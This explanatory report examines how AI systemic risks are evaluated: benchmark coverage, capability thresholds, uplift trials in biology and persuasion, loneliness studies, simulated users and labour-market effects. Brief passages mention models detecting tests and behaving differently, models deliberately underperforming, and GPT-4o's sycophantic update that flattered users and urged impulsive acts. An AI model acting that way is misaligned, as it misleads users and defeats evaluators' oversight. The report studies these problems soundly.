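| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |

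Prandi and colleagues also grouped the features under the Code's four specified risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, which is an exam, and a wrong answer about chemistry is almost no evidence of whether a model could change voters' minds.

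Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The AI model classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It classified exactly the same number as testing hallucination. This looks more like a classification error than a fact about the exam, and the experts' sample included only 30 of the exam's questions. Such errors matter less for the lowest counts. Even if the AI model had missed nine out of ten questions about weapons, there would be only about 170 among nearly 200,000.

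But the low counts do not show that developers do little testing for weapons risks. Prandi and colleagues left a benchmark called SecureBio out of the six they analysed, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used it. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from outside organisations. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can't demonstrate compliance with the Code by reporting scores on popular public benchmarks alone.

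A newer project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), starts from the legal risks and looks for suitable tests. It selected 19 public benchmarks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. It linked each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to one of the Code's four risks, so readers can find any link they disagree with. It also reworded the requests and placed them in simulated workplaces, with invented documents and earlier messages. The final score excludes results from the original wording, because models may have seen it in training.

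The scores depended heavily on how Emmerson and colleagues combined the results. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72 out of 100, where a higher score means safer behaviour. When the team counted only the worst response to each item, Llama's score fell to 36 and Gemma's to 50. Across all the models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. The worst case is often more relevant to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies.

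The basic score measures how safely a model responds, and says little about how much harm it could do if it complied. Emmerson and colleagues therefore let users of the dashboard include general capability, with this formula:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's result on an index of general ability, and *w* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the user gives to ability. With a weight of 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and an ability score of 50 gets about 63, while one with the same safety score and an ability score of 20 gets 80. The formula treats general ability as a danger in itself. This may be a sensible precaution, but no benchmark can confirm that judgement. The formula also doesn't account for whether a model's ability is in virology or tax law.

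Changing a request can also change what it tests. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered requests still concerned the same harm as the original. Only half of the reworded manipulation requests did, though that sample was very small. Readers may also trust the scores too much. Of 21 people surveyed after trying the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Emmerson and colleagues say that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance.

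Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. Realistic scenarios like those in the dashboard may make tests harder to detect, but they can't guarantee that a model won't detect them.

### When a test can rule a risk out

Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a capability test can be useful without predicting harm. If a model fails a task that is easier than causing the harm, the low score may show that it can't cause the harm, even if evaluators don't know how people will use it. This fits the narrow definition of evaluation as early warning that El Filali and Bedar quote.

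The argument has two premises: a model would need a certain ability to cause the harm, and any model with that ability would pass the test. If both are true, a model that fails the test can't cause the harm. The developer can reach this conclusion without knowing how many people want to build a weapon or how well the police would respond.

For the conclusion to hold, several conditions must be met:

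- The test must be no harder than the dangerous task, and it must measure something that the task really requires.
- The test must draw out everything the model can do, with the tools and extra training that an attacker could give it. A model that deliberately underperforms would make the result worthless.
- The tests must cover every route to the harm. A model that fails at virology might still help someone with a toxin.
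- The result must be clearly below the threshold, after allowing for chance.
- The developer must repeat the test when the model gains new tools, further training or more computing time per answer.

A model can score below a threshold by chance. Suppose it answers 78% of 300 questions correctly and the threshold is 80%. If the questions are a random sample of all those the developer could have asked, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The model's true score could be between 73% and 83%, so the developer can't rule out that it is above the threshold. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so a developer that relies on a published benchmark may have to calculate the margin of error itself.

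Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a model fails a difficult task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. This would help an attacker who could tell which attempt had worked. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the best scores came from answers that the model rarely gave, so it could solve the tasks but seldom did.

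The argument is sound when all the conditions are met, and a test needs to cover much less to support it than to support a prediction. The weapons test could clear a model that knew almost no virology without measuring practical skill, money or motive. This is a good reason for laws to require capability tests, and it helps explain why the EU Code bases its risk tiers on capabilities.

The argument stops working once a model passes. A model that answers the virology questions correctly may still be unable to help someone make a weapon, because the attacker might lack the skill or materials to use its advice. The developer's natural response is to write a harder test. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, advises making new benchmarks hard enough that the leading models initially score between 0.1% and 10%.

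That advice is sensible for measuring progress, but it can be dangerous when the goal is to rule out harm. If a test is harder than the dangerous task, a model could fail the test and still be able to do the task. A test used to rule out harm should therefore be no harder than the task. Once a model passes a test as hard as the task, no question set can show that it lacks the ability. The developer must then show that its safeguards will stop people from using the ability, or that people could not turn the model's answers into a weapon. Both are claims about what people would do, so the developer needs evidence with predictive validity.

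The argument doesn't apply to many everyday harms, because every chatbot has the ability involved. For example, a chatbot needs only to write a convincing answer to mislead people into thinking that two medicines are safe to take together. A chatbot that scored low on a medical exam would be more likely to make this error, and a high score would not rule out the harm, since users can make the same mistakes as the tenant.

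## Testing what happens when people use a model

To learn whether users make mistakes like the tenant's, researchers have to watch people use a model. They usually run a randomised experiment, which assigns volunteers by chance to use either the model or something else. If the groups are large, a difference in their results is unlikely to come from differences between the people. Careful researchers also preregister the experiment by publishing in advance the main outcome they will measure and how they will analyse the data, so they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

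Such an experiment compares people using the model with people who don't have it, and with the model on its own. Suppose the model alone solves 90% of a set of problems, people with a search engine solve 40%, and people with the model solve 45%. The model adds only five percentage points to what people could do without it, and its users get half as many right answers as it would get alone. A developer that published only the 90% would reveal neither result. The measured benefit to users also depends on what the other group is given. A medical chatbot may look helpful if that group gets no advice, but useless if they can phone a nurse.

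Some effects, such as dependence on a chatbot, take longer than one session to appear. Researchers look for these effects with longitudinal studies, in which they measure the same people repeatedly over weeks or months. These studies take longer than single-session ones, and their results are harder to interpret because participants drop out and often decide for themselves how much to use the product.

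### Medical advice

OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and similar models get near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge and pass the US medical licensing exam, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Health authorities are therefore considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. University of Oxford researchers tested how well this works in a preregistered randomised trial with about 1,300 members of the public, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

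EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither high benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly participants performed when they used the chatbots. Like the tenant, patients have to decide what to mention and then pick out the important part of the reply. EMJ warns that unsupervised use could falsely reassure patients, and says that before health systems use a chatbot widely, they need evidence that it improves people's understanding and decisions.

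A newer model might do better by asking more questions before it answers. But a higher exam score would not show that it does better, because the models in use at the time already had excellent scores.

### Laboratory work by novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether models that score well on biology benchmarks can help novices. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instructions were the goal of each task, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

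One group could search the internet but not use AI tools. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the trial. None of the models had the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

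The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But at the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

Other measures suggest that the models gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together, added after the study, estimated that AI made success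 on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, and an enormous benefit is unlikely.

Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how much a model helps in the laboratory. They suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices don't know what to ask and can't recognise a bad answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But some of the problem lay with the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A more realistic benchmark might have caught those errors without testing novices.

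Novices benefited much more when they did the work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On one coding task about DNA fragments, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which novices with AI did no better than people who had only the internet. Novices with AI often scored about as well as the models alone, or better.

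Both of these are uplift studies, and a developer could offer either as evidence under the EU Code. A developer that ran only the computer study might conclude that its model was a serious danger to biosecurity, while one that ran only the laboratory study might conclude that it wasn't. The choice of tasks matters as much as whether people take part. A computer study is informative if an attacker's main obstacle is planning, but much less so if it is keeping cells alive.

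### Loneliness and dependence

Capability tests don't measure whether people become lonelier over a month of conversations with a model. An evaluator could count how often the model encourages users to see their friends, but would still have to find out whether those users did.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They assigned some people personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest choose. They also varied whether people communicated by text or voice.

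The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising or dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used it. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use the chatbot more, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both. The result justifies further research but doesn't show that using the chatbot less would help.

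A companion paper by OpenAI and MIT researchers, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists several weaknesses of the trial. Participants had to discuss topics that may not have interested them. Four weeks may be too short for a change in well-being to appear, and the outcomes were mainly self-reported in surveys. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

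*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had some participants spend at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot for three weeks while a control group played word games. The chatbot users did not differ significantly from the control group in loneliness, social health or relationships, but they reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week and again after two.

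These trials give little support to the claim that a short daily conversation makes the average adult lonelier. They are much less reassuring about the people at greatest risk, because severe harm to ten of 981 participants would barely change the average. Assigning chatbot use also removes choice, and people who turn to a chatbot for comfort usually choose to do so. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that more than 40% of the conversations on assigned personal topics in the MIT trial involved emotional support, and that this support was better only for people who had chosen it. To study heavy users without assigning anyone to heavy use, researchers could recruit existing users and ask a randomly chosen half of them to cut back.

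### Persuasion

The EU Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation but doesn't make clear whether they must run tests with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a test can involve. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants.

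In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The models, which ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

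| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their row compares them with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use results from all three experiments. If a developer had set a risk tier at the persuasiveness of a trained campaigner, these models would have reached it, at least in text conversations.

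The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

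False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so a factuality benchmark would have been a poor predictor of persuasiveness. Experiments like these could show whether an automated grader predicts it better.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had once raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. The donations were real but small, and they came out of the bonus rather than money participants already had.

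The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first. A score taken straight after a conversation would thus overstate the lasting effect of a single exchange. It might not overstate the effect of many exchanges, which the researchers did not measure. They also point out that sustained conversations, with a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to bring about when people aren't paid to take part.

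### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

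The updated model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk and some researchers there were studying emotional reliance.

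OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers who had spent time with the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the A/B test and did not hold back the update.

OpenAI's A/B test evaluated human interaction with real users and still gave the wrong result. It measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it used to train the update, so the test partly checked whether the model had learned to get the ratings it was trained to get. A study of whether users made worse decisions, or felt worse a week later, could have given a different result.

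OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat problems with personality or reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, and to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

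The episode also exposed a gap in public reporting. OpenAI describes its safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany its big launches. It had expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Even the reports that California now requires can omit sycophancy, because their assessments cover only catastrophic risk.

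### Simulated users

Developers would save a lot of time if another AI model could replace the human participants. The evaluator gives this simulated user some background and a goal, such as rebooking a flight, and lets it talk to the model being tested. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight. The method is reliable only if simulated users behave like real ones, and the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did not.

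Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 real people. All of them acted as customers of an airline or a shop and talked to the same AI agent in 165 tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. The researchers then compared how often people and simulators did things such as express uncertainty or complain about an error. For each kind of behaviour they calculated:

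score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Here *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate. If people complained in 10% of conversations and the simulator in 5%, the score would be about 67. Identical rates would give 100. The researchers averaged six scores to get an overall score. Four covered areas of behaviour, and the other two measured how closely the agent's success rates and the users' ratings in simulated conversations matched those in conversations with real people. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7.

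The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the conversations higher than people did. A simulated tenant would probably have mentioned her fixed-term lease in her first message, and the test would have missed the problem it was meant to find.

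*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the AI agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so an evaluator can't correct the results by subtracting a few points from each. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer that relied on them could fail to notice that its product works badly for those groups.

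Zhou and colleagues report that better models do not reliably make better simulators, except perhaps within OpenAI's GPT series. Their human participants were role-playing, so people with real flights to catch might differ from the simulators even more.

Evidence is weaker on whether simulators can predict when people will rely on an AI answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared several older open models with the published results of an experiment on 50 people. The closest model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It predicted how reliance varied between subjects such as law and mathematics less accurately than assuming no variation would have. Wang and Hu had to reconstruct part of the design because the original experimenters had not published individual answers.

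Simulated users can still find faults cheaply. If an agent fails with a patient and well-informed simulated customer, it will probably also fail with a confused human one. Success with simulated users is much weaker evidence of how the agent will perform with people, so officials who receive such results under the EU Code should ask whether anyone has checked that simulator against people doing a similar task.

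### Cost, delay, ethics and short-lived results

Studies with people can be very expensive. Participants in the biology trial spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the persuasion researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour. But the largest developers can afford such studies, and many don't need a laboratory. A developer can also skip a study with novices if a capability test has already ruled out the danger, though capability tests can't rule out bad medical advice or emotional dependence.

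Delay is a harder problem. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so it could not have run an eight-week trial on each one. A conversation experiment is much faster. To study slower effects, a developer could start with an earlier version and continue after release. A law requiring completed longitudinal studies for every update would stop most updates, including ones that fix safety problems.

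The ethical objections differ between studies. A trial that teaches novices to make viruses could train would-be attackers. Hong and colleagues used a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes, split the work into separate tasks, and had an ethics board approve the protocol. Biosecurity and national security advisers assessed the risks of publishing the study and authorised its publication. These precautions also made the trial less like a real attack.

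Persuasion studies may leave participants with false beliefs, and the follow-up suggests that a small part of the effect can last for months. Researchers can reduce this harm by correcting false claims at the end. An ethics board may also reasonably object to a loneliness study that encourages vulnerable people to use a chatbot every day. The strongest reply is that companies already offer the same chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom never agreed to an experiment and have no researcher checking on them. Avoiding research won't protect users from these chatbots, though that doesn't excuse a careless study.

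Results also go out of date. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Findings about people may last longer than findings about a particular model. Novices will probably keep struggling to recognise a bad answer, and the link between the number of claims and persuasion held for human persuaders as well as AI. Reassuring results go out of date fastest. Studies of early AI systems found that they were on average no more persuasive than people, and a regulator still relying on those studies would badly underestimate what models can do now.

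## Testing effects on institutions, markets and public life

A randomised experiment can show how a chatbot affects the people who take part, but not what happens to a job market or a school system once almost everyone uses one. Before release, evaluators at the systemic-impact layer can only predict these wider effects.

Some effects appear only when a model is widely used. Suppose a model writes job applications for 500 volunteers, who then get more interviews than other applicants. If it wrote everybody's applications, employers would still have the same number of jobs to fill, and they might stop reading cover letters. Other effects take years to appear. A firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 may not run short of experienced staff for ten years. An effect may also depend on many people using similar models. If one bank's model misreads the news, that bank loses money, but if forty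 banks' models make the same mistake, the banks may all sell at once.

### Small effects on very many people

An effect can be too small for a trial to detect and still matter to a country. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. A standardised effect (*d*) of 0.02 moves the average person's score by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

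n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.02, the formula gives 16 / 0.0004, or 40,000 people per group. Halving the effect would quadruple that number. Two equal groups totalling 981 people, the size of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial on loneliness, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 or more, nine times the 0.02 effect.

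Suppose that a billion people use a model, that their scores on a depression questionnaire follow a bell curve, and that 5% of them score above the level at which doctors become concerned. If the model raised everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations, about 2 million more people would score above that level.

After release, a large developer could easily give each of two versions of a model to 40,000 users. It would then have trouble measuring the effects, because it records clicks and ratings but seldom knows who became depressed or lost a job. Comparing the two versions would also miss any harm that both cause.

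Measuring effects that pass from person to person requires even larger trials. To learn how a model changes local hiring, researchers would have to give it to whole towns, and people in the same town tend to have similar outcomes. With 500 participants per town and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the required number of participants grows by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about six. The trial would need about 240,000 people in 480 towns for each group.

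### What each method can establish

Developers can offer forecasts before release. Labour forecasters often start with exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a model could do or speed up. Manning and Aguirre also estimated which groups and places could adapt if they lost jobs to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. But exposure alone does not determine how employment will change. If a model lets one designer do the work of two, a studio may halve its staff, or it may cut its prices and win more customers. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if they state a number, a date and a comparison group in advance.

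Surveys can reach people who are not a company's customers, but answers about the future are often unreliable. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites two surveys of American employers' plans for hiring the graduates of 2026. In the autumn the median plan was to cut hiring by 2.4%, but by the spring it was to increase hiring by 5.6%. Researchers can get more reliable results by linking survey answers to official records. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) describes a Danish study in which Humlum and Vestergaard did this and found that AI had little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

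Usage data show what people ask a model to do. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by work task. It also estimates how often people hand a task over and how often they work on it with the model. Such data could show that accountants have begun to delegate bookkeeping, but not whether accounting firms then hired fewer trainees. They also leave out any use of other companies' models.

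In a natural experiment, an outside event changes some people's situation and leaves similar people largely unaffected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, describes studies that treated the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. Four months after the release, writing jobs on one online labour platform had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Freelance markets suit this method because clients can react within days. The results support a causal claim only if nothing else affected writers differently at the same time.

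Simulations let researchers compare an artificial economy with and without AI. In the main scenario of *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI workers cost 70% of a human wage and raise the unemployment rate by 4.1 percentage points. The increase is 8.3 points when they first arrive, but shrinks to 2.9 by the middle of the run as firms expand and dismissed people find work. Human employment falls by 12.2 workers. Even when firms can't dismiss anyone, human employment falls by 5.0 workers because AI workers fill some of the openings.

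These figures depend on the assumed price of AI and cost of firing, so they are not predictions for any real country. But they suggest that evaluators should track hiring as well as layoffs, and measure more than once. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which includes data on 84 American industries from 1978 to 1998, similarly argues that job losses show up before job creation. An early measurement could therefore make the lasting effect look worse than it is.

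### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of a systemic effect comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees of firms that use ADP, an American payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The difference arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, since dismissals and resignations did not increase. Employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

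Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government household survey to look for harm and found little. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but fell outside the official definition of unemployment was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly either.

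Both findings could be correct. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but now works in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but still counts as employed. In the payroll sample, the exposed jobs made up about 57% of young people's employment in 2022, so their 11% fall would on its own have cut total employment in the age group by about 6%. Growth in other jobs offset most of this, and the total fell by 1.9%. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring* reports that average summer unemployment among graduates has ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022. A rise of half a point due to AI would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

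The payroll figure probably overstates the national effect. In the ADP sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell 13.2 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024. In a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and could have been zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. Using Census Bureau records, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that the rates at which workers found or switched jobs fell more among those with high AI exposure and adoption than among others.

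The cause of the decline is harder to establish. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains it better than AI does, because managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who aren't in the office. The two explanations are difficult to separate because they mostly apply to the same jobs. Across occupations, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the occupations in the same order.

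Researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered exposure to AI or to remote work alone, a large (two-standard-deviation) increase in either predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Their data end in 2025, and they do not rule out a strong effect of AI on the labour market.

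The timing also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as the economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York linked graduate unemployment to remote jobs and found that AI didn't explain the increase, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence of a link with remote work.

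Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI exposure still predicts a decline in their data after they account for remote work. With that adjustment, the estimated shortfall among young workers in the most exposed jobs falls from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. The decline also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home. Receptionists, bank tellers and file clerks are useful test cases because they have high AI exposure but little remote work, though older software may have been replacing them too.

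The estimated shortfall shrinks much more, by half to 9.1 points, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation. This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, harmed graduates' prospects. But AI may be best at replacing the knowledge that people learn through formal education, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They can't tell from the data alone which interpretation is right.

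The continuing decline is evidence against a simple return to normal after the pandemic. Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in 2020, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they then fell about 18 points further. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude.

AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) calls both the size of the effect and the reasons for it unresolved. Deming suggests that remote work divided junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine can handle, so some jobs may have been lost only because of remote work and AI together.

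### Similar answers for everyone

Similarity between outputs is easier to study in a laboratory than effects on employment. If 1,000 people write short stories and choose equally often among 50 plots, two randomly chosen stories have a 2% chance of sharing a plot. If a model's suggestions lead 40% of the writers to use the same plot and the rest divide evenly among the other 49, the chance rises to about 17%. Each writer may have a better story than before, so an evaluator who rated the stories one at a time could miss the change.

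In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models requests that have many good answers. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models also produced very similar answers. When the team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. A user who switches to another company's model for a new idea might well get the same one.

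People also change how they write when a model helps them. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about topics from their own culture with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

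An experiment of this size can show how models make writing more alike, but not how much a country's newspapers, songs or school essays will change. Writers may get tired of the phrases the model uses most, and publishers may start paying more for work that stands out. To measure the change, researchers would have to sample published writing for years and compare it with comparable writing from before people used the models.

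Evaluators must also decide when similar answers are harmful. Tenants with the same kind of lease should be told the same, correct notice period, but students who ask for an essay topic should probably get different suggestions. Shared mistakes are dangerous even when they are rare. If 100 hospitals use different tools that each miss a drug interaction in 1% of cases, the mistakes will probably be scattered across different patients. If they all use models that miss it for the same kind of patient, every hospital will miss it for those patients, and a second opinion from another hospital won't help.

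### Assigning an effect to one developer

Legal duties fall on particular companies, and the EU and Californian duties concern risks from a developer's own models. Most of this research, however, concerns AI in general. The payroll records and the household survey don't show which company's model an employer bought, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't add that information because the firms in their data are anonymous.

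Even perfect sales records might not be enough to determine how many job losses one developer caused. Suppose researchers agreed that AI had eliminated 100,000 entry-level jobs, and that one developer had half the market. Dividing the losses in proportion to market share would assign it 50,000. But if that developer had never released its model, most of its customers might have bought a rival's, and 95,000 of the jobs might have disappeared anyway. By that reasoning, it caused only 5,000 of the losses. If the same were true of every developer, each could claim that it made little difference, although together they eliminated 100,000 jobs.

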